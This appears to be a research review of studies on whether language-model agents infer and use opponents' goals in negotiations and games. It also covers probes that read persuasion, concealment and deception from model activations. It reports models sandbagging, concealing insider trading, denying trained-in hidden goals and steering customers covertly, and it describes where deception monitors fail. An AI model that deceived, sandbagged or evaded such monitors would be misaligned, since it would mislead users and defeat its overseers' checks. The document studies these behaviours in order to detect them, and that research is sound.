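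Jafari and colleagues had Llama 3 models read the negotiations, then tried to recover the priorities with a linear probe on the last token and with a trained decoder. The decoder, a kind of activation verbalizer, received the activations for the whole conversation. The table gives the best results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Method | First person's priorities | Second person's priorities | Both |
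|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 18% | 28% | 4% |
| Trained decoder | 62% | 70% | 46% |

Three items can be ranked in six ways, so if an answer counts as correct only when the whole ranking is right, guessing would score about 17% for one person and 3% for both. By that measure, the linear probe did only slightly better than chance. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the information exists but that a single token doesn't hold enough of it.

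The decoder may also have succeeded through text inversion, because it received the activations for every token. In that case, Llama's activations would contain what people said about water and firewood, but no estimate of what they wanted. The same objection applies to a second experiment, in which the decoder predicted the prices that buyers and sellers had in mind on Craigslist, a site for second-hand goods. Its predictions were nearly perfect for the best models, but buyers and sellers sometimes stated their prices outright.

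Jafari and colleagues also tested whether such information could affect what a model writes. They altered the model's activations to strengthen the correct belief, desire or intention at a point in a negotiation, then had it write the next message. Other language models judged whether this message or one from the unaltered model was closer to what the person had actually written. The altered model won 63% of comparisons at one model size and 67% at the other. This suggests that a model can use information about people's priorities when a researcher supplies it, but does not show that the unaltered model was using its own estimate.

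*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), a study of personalised recommendations, reports a more discouraging result. It examined a model's activations for written profiles of users. The profiles formed neat groups, but these matched the favourite genres of 1,500 users, taken from their review histories, no better than chance. The groups reflected the wording of the profiles, so it would have been a mistake to read them as evidence of users' preferences. Grouping picks up only the largest differences between activations, so a weaker direction for taste could still exist.

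In both studies the model only read text, with no stake in the camping supplies and no message to send that would work better if it knew who needed the water. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studies a model in a position closer to the seller's, decoding hidden facts about a game from the model's activations when it is about to make a move.

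## Do agents work out what an opponent wants, and do they use it?

In a game, researchers can set an opponent's goals or rules and then check an agent's estimates against them. These experiments suggest that language-model agents can often say what an opponent wants or predict what it will do, but don't always gain from knowing it. In a simulated car sale, telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. In rock-paper-scissors, the strongest models spotted their opponents' patterns sooner than people did and won more often.

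This evidence comes from what agents choose and write, not from their activations. The games can show what a model can do with information about an opponent, but not how the network represents that information. The written reasoning may also not match the computation that picks a move.

### A car sale with private priorities

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had copies of the open model Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. Buyer and seller had to agree on ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, servicing and accessories. For each trial, the researchers randomly drew how much each side cared about each term. A deal x was worth

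U(x) = θ · φ(x)

to an agent, where φ(x) describes the deal as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and θ holds the agent's private weights. The buyer always wanted a lower price and the seller a higher one, but both might prefer a sedan. The researchers rescaled the results so that 0 was the point at which an agent would walk away and 1 was its best possible deal.

The experiment had four conditions, with 100 trials in each. The buyer, the seller, both, or neither received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The list came with advice to use the other side's critical items as leverage and to offer just enough for that side to accept. An agent that could follow this advice should have done better with the list than without it.

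| Who had the list | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Joint welfare | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's utility rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is about three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is less than twice its own, so it could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated this with another open model, DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost only 0.016. The safer conclusion is that the list helped the buyer but not the seller.

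The agents did notice the list. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract from each agent's written reasoning what it thought the other side wanted. They counted a belief as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and the right direction, such as a lower price. Accuracy for informed buyers passed 70% by the middle of the negotiation. Before any offer, one informed buyer wrote that the seller wanted a higher price, a sedan and annual servicing, and that it could push on the trade-in and the down payment. However, these agents only needed to repeat the answers in their prompts. Agents without the list also did better than chance, which is better evidence that they inferred something from the conversation.

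### Concessions without a return

To see what the agents did with their beliefs, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. They measured how far the agent had moved towards what it thought the other side wanted (c), and how far it had moved towards what it wanted itself (g):

c = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

g = (1/K) × Σ s × Δ

Here Δ is the change in a term. For the concession c, the sum runs over the terms the agent mentions in its reasoning, and d is +1 or −1 depending on the direction it thinks the other side prefers. For the agent's own gain g, the sum runs over the K terms that matter most to the agent, and s is the direction the agent itself prefers.

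Suppose a seller cares most about the price and the trade-in value, so K = 2, and believes that the buyer wants the car soon. If the seller shortens the delivery time by 0.2 and raises the price by 0.1, then c is 0.2 and g is 0.05, so the seller has given something and got something in return. If the seller only shortens the delivery time, c is still 0.2 but g is 0.

When agents made concessions, their own gain was typically close to zero or negative. If only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return. The measure is a little harsh on its own, because a tough bargainer who opens with an extreme demand and slowly retreats will also have a negative g. But the final deals show the same weakness. When the two sides wanted different options for things like the model or the interior, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior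 got almost the same price as those who didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to force the agents to trade by requiring each one, before every offer, to name something to give, something to ask for in return, and a package combining the two. This requirement did not bring informed pairs closer to an efficient deal, meaning one that neither side could improve on without hurting the other. Their average distance from such a deal was 0.053 without the requirement and 0.058 with it, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

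The agents could write down a single trade but could not plan a series of them. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered accessories in return for cutting the allowance to $5,000. Each package made sense on its own, but the seller's undid the buyer's.

The list gave the agents most of P(w | history), the planning rule's estimate of what the other side wants. They still had to predict how the other side would respond to each offer and choose the offer that was best for them. The experiment doesn't show which step failed. The prompts may also have contributed, because they told every agent that making a deal was important and that it should converge on terms that suited both sides.

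### When agents have to infer the priorities

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) staged 160 negotiations, each over five issues and presented as either a job offer or a supply contract. Each agent saw only its own payoffs, as is usual in real negotiations. Afterwards, the researchers gave a model the transcript and one side's payoffs and asked what the other side cared about most. It was right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It did about as well when the prompt addressed it as an outside analyst rather than as the negotiator.

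Some of that accuracy came from the analyst assuming that the other side's priorities were like its own. Li and colleagues kept the transcript the same but changed the analyst's payoffs. The analyst correctly named the other side's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own payoffs matched that side's priorities, but only 51.6% of the time when they were reversed. A model that relied only on the transcript would have given the same answer in both cases. A selling agent with the same habit might decide that a buyer is in a hurry because the agent itself wants a quick sale.

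The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of the negotiations, but the deals were poor. On one of the five issues, both sides wanted the same outcome and only had to notice that they agreed, yet 76.6% of their deals settled on a different outcome. Deals chosen at random from those acceptable to both sides would do so about 75% of the time.

*PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) found the same mixture of easy agreement and poor results in a pricing test. Language models sold packages of car options to simulated buyers over at most five rounds. The models could see details such as the buyer's age and income bands, but not how much the buyer would pay. They closed more than 99% of their deals, but the best model earned an average of $6,749, compared with $6,572 for random play and $14,774 for a simple concession rule.

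These sellers may have had some idea of what their buyers would pay but still earned low profits because they agreed too readily. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites work by Qian and co-authors in which models accepted trades where a person would have held out.

### Rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots

Rock-paper-scissors gives players no reason to accommodate each other, because only one can win a round. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models play 300-round games against 15 bots, with 20 games per pairing. Brockbank and Vul had built the bots for an earlier study with 411 people, so Wang and colleagues could compare the models with human players.

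Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule 90% of the time. The simplest plays the move that would have beaten its own last move, so it cycles from rock to paper to scissors. The most complex bases its move on the result of the last round and how it changed its move the time before. The other eight look for patterns in the player's moves and play the move that beats the one they predict. For example, one counts how often the player follows rock with paper. A player can exploit any of them by working out what it tracks.

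Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People who kept playing eventually reached similar win rates. Against the three hardest fixed-rule bots, people did little better than random play, while the three models could exploit two of them. The hardest pattern-seeking bots exploited people but not these models. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, did worse than people, and its win rate against the fixed-rule bots fell as the games went on.

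The models received the full record of the game before every move, whereas people saw the result of each round and had to remember earlier rounds. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from having this record rather than from reasoning better about it.

### Programs that imitate the players

To find out what the stronger models were doing differently, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites programs with a language model and keeps the ones that score best. Each program predicted a player's next move from the game so far and was scored on accuracy and simplicity. For people and for each model, they then studied the simplest program whose accuracy was within 0.005 of the best.

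All the chosen programs contained an opponent model, which predicted the opponent's next move by counting its past moves. The programs for the stronger models kept more detailed counts.

| Player | What the program counts | Number of counts |
|---|---|---|
| People and GPT OSS 120B | How often the opponent plays each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | How often each move follows each other move | 9 |
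| GPT-5.1 | How often each move follows each pair of moves | 27 |

The bot that cycles from rock to paper to scissors plays each move about a third of the time over a long game, so the three counts of how often it plays each move don't help predict its next one. The nine counts of which move follows which would show that paper follows rock about 90% of the time, so a player who had just seen rock could choose scissors.

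This does not prove that Gemini or GPT-5.1 keeps such a table. Wang and colleagues describe the programs as hypotheses and suggest looking inside the models for matching computations. The programs also contain another possible explanation, because those for people, Gemini and GPT-5.1 recorded how well each move had scored after each combination of previous moves. Against the cycling bot, this record would soon favour scissors after rock, so the player could win without predicting the bot.

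Even if the programs are right, their opponent models are richer than people's only in that they keep more counts. They do not represent what the opponent wants or believes. They also omit the possibility that the opponent is modelling the player, which a manipulator would need to consider.

### Opponents that reason about the player

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility with three levels of rock-paper-scissors opponent. A level 0 opponent doesn't model the player, a level 1 opponent predicts the player's next move, and a level 2 opponent also considers that the player may be predicting its moves. GPT-5 scored higher than people at every level, and its scores rose as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people's scores fell.

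Sohail and colleagues also used a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 played the employee against an algorithm that adapted to its moves, and it earned about as much as people did. Of the explanations they compared, the best predictor of GPT-5's choices was that it considered how its own move would change the employer's next one. This is close to the second claim in the chain, that an agent represents how its acts would affect the other party. But under this explanation GPT-5 would have changed its move in 43% of rounds, and it actually did so in 53%.

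Higher earnings don't necessarily mean that an agent predicted its opponent well. When Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, was asked to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its average score rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. Players that changed their moves more often generally earned more in this game, so the instruction may have helped by making the model's moves less predictable.

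### Separating play, prediction and belief in hide-and-seek

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) introduces a test that scores separately whether an agent works out what its opponent wants and whether it uses that knowledge. Two players each choose one of two actions at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse.

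The main opponents are algorithms that update their beliefs by known rules. The simplest learns how often the player chooses each action. The next assumes that the player is such a learner and tries to predict it, and the most complex adds another step of the same kind. The researchers can therefore calculate two numbers before every round: b, the probability that the opponent assigns to the player choosing action 1, and q, the probability that the opponent will choose action 1 itself. The model's estimates of both can be scored by their mean squared error:

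error = average of (estimate − true value)²

A model can choose well with a poor estimate of q. If the opponent is seeking and q is 0.9, the model should hide by choosing the other action. A model that estimates q at 0.6 will make the same choice, so its payoff won't reveal the mistake.

Training can widen this gap between play and prediction. After Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the best replies from recorded games, its average result over 50 rounds against the most complex of these opponents improved in both roles. As seeker, it went from losing 13.5 points to gaining 2.3, and as hider, its loss shrank from 14.4 points to 1.2. Random choices would score about 0, so the training seems mainly to have stopped the opponent from exploiting the model. A version that had also learned to write out its strategy played better too, but its error in predicting q on recorded games was 0.131,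 compared with 0.052 for always answering 0.5.

The written strategies also show why a model's stated reasoning is an unreliable guide to its choice. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a prediction of the opponent's action, then the best reply, then its final choice. The final choice always matched the stated best reply, but when the model played as seeker, that reply fitted its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions, so the prediction usually wasn't the reason for the choice.

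### What GPT-5.4 could infer and what it could use

Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. When it had to infer the opponent's belief b from 24 recorded matches, its error was 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 0.5. GPT-5.4's estimates were clearly inaccurate, though they could still have risen and fallen with the true beliefs. The constant guess was also hard to beat because the opponents' beliefs stayed fairly close to 0.5.

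GPT-5.4 could use a correct belief when given one. On 54 decisions from six matches, it chose the best action 36 times (66.7%) when given its own earlier estimates of b and 52 times (96.3%) when given the true values. Beliefs taken from other matches led to worse choices than the true ones, so the model was responding to the belief's content and not just to the presence of a number.

This does not require much understanding of the opponent. If a seeker believes the player will choose action 1, it will probably choose action 1 too, so the player should choose action 2. A model that follows this rule would do well with the true belief. The test also covered only six matches, and because the games were recorded, the opponent couldn't react to GPT-5.4's choices.

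GPT-5.4's weakness seems to be inferring the opponent's state from its behaviour. When Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's exact rules, it could usually calculate q almost perfectly. Without the rules, its error in predicting q was about 0.06. A predictor they trained specifically on these opponents reached an error of 0.019 from the same histories, so the histories contained useful information. However, that predictor had the advantage of seeing many games against the same kinds of opponent, which GPT-5.4 had not seen.

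### Why knowing the opponent pays in some games and not others

The difficulty seems to lie in using information about the opponent in the car sale, and in working it out in hide-and-seek. Sellers who knew what the buyer wanted didn't benefit from it, while GPT-5.4 benefited at once from a belief that it couldn't work out for itself. Differences between the games explain much of this. Hide-and-seek has only two actions, and a correct belief nearly always determines which one is better. A seller who knows that a buyer wants a sedan still has to decide when to offer one and what to ask for in return, which requires predicting how the buyer will react to several possible offers and then to the offers that follow.

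Rock-paper-scissors is easier in both respects. The fixed-rule bots repeat the same pattern for 300 rounds, so the player has plenty of time to learn it, and every prediction has an obvious winning reply. A high win rate there is weak evidence that the same model could exploit what a car buyer wants.

The models also differ. The car sale used Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest rock-paper-scissors players were models from Google and OpenAI, and the tests of supplied beliefs used GPT-5.4. None of these studies ran the same model through all three games, so some of the difference in results may come from the models' ability rather than the game.

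Another possibility is that the sellers used what they knew for the buyer's benefit. The planning rule doesn't specify what an agent values. If an agent partly values reaching agreement or pleasing the other side, estimating the buyer's wants more accurately will help it make offers the buyer likes. The car-sale results fit this fairly well, since the buyer gained when only the seller had the list. Such an agent would have an opponent model and use it to choose its actions, but neither fact would be visible in its profits. If so, new instructions or further training could lead the seller to use the same knowledge against the buyer.

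Engineers built an opponent model into Cicero. When an agent has no such built-in model, how well it does against an opponent doesn't show whether it has formed one. A player can win by remembering only which moves have worked, and an informed seller can lose despite having an opponent model.

### Evidence from newer models

These findings could soon be out of date. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 does better than people at rock-paper-scissors, and they contrast this with a similar 2024 study by Fan and co-authors, in which GPT-3.5 did no better than random play and GPT-4 did worse than people. The models in the car sale are also much less capable than today's best models, so their failure to plan a series of trades may not apply to newer systems.

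*Who Should Know What?* (November 2026) includes a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, in bargaining experiments that vary what each side knows. In one published conversation between two copies of the model, the item cost the seller 35 and was worth 41.4 to the buyer. Any price in between would have benefited both, but one agent's action contradicted its explanation, a safeguard blocked the trade, and both earned nothing. A single conversation doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that what a model does can still differ from what it writes.

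None of these games required an agent to change what its opponent believed, which is central to manipulation. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (June 2026) tests whether models can plan actions that give other agents particular beliefs without persuading them in conversation. For example, an agent could frame another for its own misconduct by planting misleading evidence and hiding evidence to the contrary. The best models could plan to change beliefs this way, but they succeeded more often when the change was not deceptive.

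## Can persuasion, concealment and deception be read from a model's activations?

A model that reads a finished transcript can represent only what the text reveals, while the model that wrote the text may also represent what it left out. For example, if someone selling a flat invents a rival buyer, anyone who reads the conversation can see that the claim puts pressure on the real buyer, but only the seller knows it is false. Researchers have found signs of persuasion in the activations of models that read transcripts, and signs of concealment and lying in the activations of models that concealed information or lied. Probes for deception often fail on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data, although larger probes trained on more varied data have recently done much better. None of these experiments shows a model planning to manipulate someone.

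### The acting model and the reading model

| Experiment | Who wrote the text | Model whose activations researchers read |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversations | GPT models or people | Llama 3.2 3B, reading transcripts |
| Chameleon game | Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen3 32B | The same model, choosing its word |
| Tests for lies | The model under test | The same model |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Llama 3.3 70B | The same model, reading the record of the game |
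| Diplomacy | Qwen3-235B | Gemma 3 27B, reading transcripts |

A copy of the selling agent would compute the same activations as the original if it received exactly the same text, including any private instructions. But the models used to read conversations are usually different from the agent, and they often receive less text than it did. Their activations are therefore weak evidence of what the agent represented when it wrote its messages, though these models can be useful for sorting large numbers of conversations.

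### Persuasion in finished conversations

*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, as it processed conversations between a persuader and another person. One probe predicted whether the persuasion succeeded. Another predicted whether the persuader appealed to logic, to emotion or to credibility. Five more predicted whether the other person was high or low in each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 for each class.

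The researchers tested the probes on two collections of conversations. In DailyPersuasion, GPT-4 agents talk for about 10 turns. In PersuasionForGood, which averages 20 turns, one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity, and succeeds if the other person decides to donate. Most attempts in both collections succeeded, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 generate more failed ones.

They scored the success probe by its AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure:

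AUROC = P(score of a success > score of a failure)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In DailyPersuasion, the AUROC stayed low for most of the conversation and then reached 1 on the second-last turn. In PersuasionForGood, it peaked at turns 8, 10 and 12, around the middle. The person being persuaded typically announces a decision at these points, so the probe seems mainly to detect an answer already given. An agent planning its appeal would need to predict the answer beforehand.

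The probe could also register politeness as agreement. In one failed persuasion attempt, its estimate dropped when the person wrote that they chose their own charities, then rose again when the conversation ended with "Have a nice day!"

At detecting whether persuasion had succeeded, the probe did about as well at its peak as asking Llama did, and both peaked at about the same turns. The comparison for types of appeal is harder to interpret because GPT-4 and a human annotator often disagreed about the right label (their agreement was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore used GPT-4.1 Nano's labels as the reference. On most turns, the probe's mix of logical, emotional and credibility appeals was closer to this reference than the mix Llama gave when asked, but GPT-4.1 Nano's labels may themselves be wrong.

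Among the personality traits, the probe was the best method for extraversion, but prompting Llama worked better for conscientiousness. Probe readings of low agreeableness or high neuroticism at turns 3 to 5 flagged many of the failed persuasion attempts with few false alarms. But in one of the published examples, the person had already said in those turns that they didn't want to donate, so the probe may have been detecting the refusal rather than a personality trait.

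The main advantage of the probes is that they can score every turn with almost no extra compute once a model has computed its activations. Jaipersaud and colleagues expect them to be most useful on a model that is itself doing the persuading, but they didn't test this. Their results show that a small model can recognise persuasion in a text, even when no AI took part in the conversation.

### Concealing a secret word

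*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) reads the activations of models that had to hide information themselves. The models played The Chameleon, a party game in which all players see the same list of 16 words, and all but one, the chameleon, know which one is the secret word. Each player says one word in turn, and the group then votes on who the chameleon is. A chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing the secret word.

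Suppose the secret word is "lion". A player who says "mane" shows that they know the word but gives it away to the chameleon, while a player who says "animal" protects the word but looks like the chameleon. Players don't have to lie, but they do have to judge how much others will infer from their clues.

In 100 four-player games between copies of GPT-5, the group caught the chameleon 64% of the time but never won, because the chameleon guessed the secret word every time it was caught. The group could have won 23% of games by giving uninformative clues and always voting for the same player. That player would be the chameleon a quarter of the time and would then guess wrongly 15 times in 16.

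Karabag and colleagues looked for a representation of concealment by telling Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B how much to reveal, on a scale where 1 meant being cryptic. They recorded activations from the middle layers just as the model was about to say its word. These activations varied most along a direction that tracked the instructed level. Without an instruction, Llama's activations fell at about level 6.

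They made a steering vector that pointed towards concealment by subtracting the average activations at level 9 from the average at level 3, then rescaled it to a length of 1 before setting the strength of the push. Four games with words from a single category were enough to calculate the vector. The table gives the results of 100 games in each condition, with the same model playing the chameleon.

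| Players who knew the word | Caught the chameleon | Caught chameleon guessed the word | Group won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unchanged | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Llama, told to be cryptic | 22% | 68% | 7% |
| Llama, steered | 21% | 48% | 11% |
| Qwen, unchanged | 38% | 71% | 11% |
| Qwen, told to be cryptic | 40% | 68% | 13% |
| Qwen, steered | 41% | 56% | 18% |

Steering protected the secret better than instructions did, but the samples were small. For Llama, the chameleon's correct guesses fell from about 38 out of 44 to 10 out of 21, which is unlikely to be chance. For Qwen, they fell from 27 out of 38 to 23 out of 41, which could be chance. Both models also won more games, but those increases could be chance too. Against a GPT-5 chameleon, steering lowered the rate of correct guesses from 82% to 63% for Llama but only from 91% to 88% for Qwen.

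The steering was also very strong, at 16 units, while Llama's activations moved by about 6 units across the whole range of instructed levels. Llama may have used vaguer words partly because such strong steering disrupted its processing. Making the models' word choices more random did not protect the secret, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Steering with random directions of the same length would be a better test.

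The direction could control how much a word reveals without representing anyone the model is hiding the secret from. Karabag and colleagues derived it from instructions to reveal more or less, and a model could follow those instructions by choosing a more or less specific word. They suspect that the models lose because they misjudge what others can infer. When GPT-4.1 played the chameleon, it guessed the secret from the first player's word alone about 85% of the time. If they are right, the models can control how much they reveal but are poor at predicting its effect on the listener. The second claim in the chain requires the ability to predict that effect.

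Models can also hold back an opinion. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) made various open models choose sides on moral and policy questions, then trained probes on their activations to predict whether a model agreed with a user's request. On policy questions, Ministral followed the user's stated leaning almost perfectly, but a probe still identified the model's own side with 88% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53%. The models' own positions influenced their answers more when users asked for advice. The probe therefore detected an opinion that the answer could hide, but a model can have an opinion without intending to persuade anyone of it.

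### Training a probe to detect deception

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The researcher gives a model the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", under two prompts, one telling it to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. The researcher then trains a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart, leaving out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true, and hoping that it learns the intention to deceive instead.

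To score a new reply, the researcher averages the probe's scores over the reply's tokens. The probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 in tests where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation (sandbagging).

An alarm also needs a threshold, which proved hard to set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the original code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens even though the alarm used the average score of a whole reply. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies in a set of role-playing scenarios. Even if the false-alarm rate really were 1%, a million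 honest replies would produce 10,000 false alarms.

### How the probes did on other lies

Natarajan and colleagues tested this kind of probe on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies by Gemma 2 9B. They also trained probes with 23 other pairs of prompts, most of which described a specific type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. The table gives the AUROC on five of the ten sets.

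| Test set | Original prompts | Best specific prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A game of convincing lies | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

On the last set, the original probe did worse than guessing because it tended to score honest replies higher than lies. The scores in the last column are inflated because the researchers picked the best prompts for each set after seeing the results. Averaged over all ten sets, the AUROC was 0.689 with the original prompts and 0.797 with the best prompts for each set, but only 0.721 with a single probe that they chose in advance. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained about 71% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer less than 3%.

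When Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on examples from each set, nine of the ten reached an AUROC of at least 0.993. Some of these probes may have picked up quirks of their own set, but the result suggests that the activations contained the information and that the original probe used the wrong direction to read it.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found the same problem in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on role-playing scenarios had an AUROC of 0.874 on one insider-trading test, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on examples from the tests scored between 0.869 and 0.950. Yoo and Skapars then restricted the role-playing probe to a few of the main directions in its training data, choosing those that worked best on labelled examples from each test. With 13 to 15 directions, the two lower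 scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832.

In practice, nobody would have labelled examples of an unknown kind of deception. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe each direction and pick those that seemed likely to apply elsewhere. This recovered most of the improvement on the insider-trading test (AUROC 0.881) but little of it on sandbagging (0.662). The directions the original probe relied on most seemed to reflect surface features of the role-playing scenarios. A seller's lies to buyers could differ from those scenarios as much as the two tests do.

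### Models trained to keep a secret

Most of these tests told a model to lie or put it in a situation that encouraged lying. Cooney and colleagues instead trained 13 models, built from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, to have a secret and deny it. One assumes that its user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. Others make up academic citations or deliberately fail mathematics questions in English.

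A model that denies something is lying only if it believes that thing is true. Cooney and colleagues therefore kept only conversations in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the secret, and tested some of the models on new tasks where the secret mattered. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5.

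Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.85 when prompts told the original Qwen models to lie, but 0.52 on the models with secrets. The threshold caused some of this drop, since the AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Cooney and colleagues also trained a probe that reads the activations at the model's answer to the question "did you lie in the last message?" Its score fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected conversations where the reasoning revealed the secret.

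They then prompted an ordinary Qwen model to conceal the user's gender, without training it to do so. The first probe still did no better than guessing, so it apparently couldn't detect this kind of lie at all. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training the secret into the model had made it harder to detect.

### Larger probes and more varied lies

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results so far in *Telling FIBS*, a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI. They collected about 163,000 conversations of 28 kinds. In most of them, someone asks the model a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the model answers truthfully or falsely. The conversation contains enough information to tell whether the answer is truthful. Their largest probe is a small neural network that reads activations from six layers and many tokens, whereas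 a standard linear probe reads one layer.

The researchers tested the probes on seven types of secret-keeping model from Cooney and colleagues, plus one of their own. Each model denied having a particular hidden goal, whether or not it had that goal. The researchers removed the written reasoning, so the same denial could be a lie from one model and the truth from another. They added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probes' scores for "Yes" and "No".

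The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that concealed the user's gender. It was 0.63 for the model that fails mathematics questions, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model failing one. Hollinsworth and colleagues think that without such an example, this model may not believe it has the goal.

Their own test model resembles the dishonest seller. When its prompt says that the user is a business customer, it responds to questions about computer chips by steering the user towards renting from a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denies doing so. It behaves normally when the prompt says that the user is on the free plan. For business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. For free users, it flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal. Hollinsworth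 and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when the user is on the free plan. An inspector who used the probe while questioning the model as a free user could therefore fail to detect that it misleads business customers.

It is also unclear how much the probe adds to asking the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how strongly each model's answer to the follow-up question leaned towards admitting the lie, regardless of the answer it would finally have given. Across the eight models, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this measure and 0.908 for the largest probe. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) likewise found that asking a censored model to judge its own answers detected falsehoods well, although probes were faster and used less compute.

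These results are much better than the earlier ones, but all the hidden goals came from deliberate training. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers have no way to test whether a detector works on strategic deception. The newer test models reduce this problem because researchers can check some of their beliefs. But tests on these models still can't show how well a detector would work on a model that learned to deceive people without being deliberately trained to.

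### Misleading people without lying

A detector for lies would miss much of what counts as manipulation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes to detect statements the model believes are false, and deliberately excluded true but misleading ones. Such a probe would probably not flag the seller's message when it reports the week's four viewings but leaves out the lack of offers.

Agents may often deceive through equivocation, such as vague or evasive answers. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a study by Milkowski and Weninger of Among Us, a game in which some players secretly sabotage the rest. The language models in the study deceived others mostly by equivocating and told fewer outright lies. To account for this variety, *AgentDecept* (2026) sets separate probe targets for false reports, concealment and equivocation.

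Even a probe that detected persuasion, concealment and deception would not be enough to identify manipulation. For example, a negotiator who refuses to reveal their highest price is concealing something without manipulating anyone. To distinguish such a case from manipulation, a researcher would also need to know what effect the agent expected its words to have on the other person.

### A feature labelled "trickery"

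Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a shortcut, because some of their features already have labels that mention other people. In a small, informal experiment, copies of Llama 3.3 70B played up to 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. When an agent was told always to betray, a feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" was highly active. That isn't enough to show that the agent was thinking about tricking its partner.

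A simpler explanation is that the features were responding to the text the model was processing. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that it was under arrest, that confessing could set it free while the other prisoner served ten years, and that it might fear the other would confess. They measured the features at the end of the game, as the model processed a message with the full record of play. A feature that responds to stories of betrayal should be active on such a text, whether or not the model plans to betray anyone.

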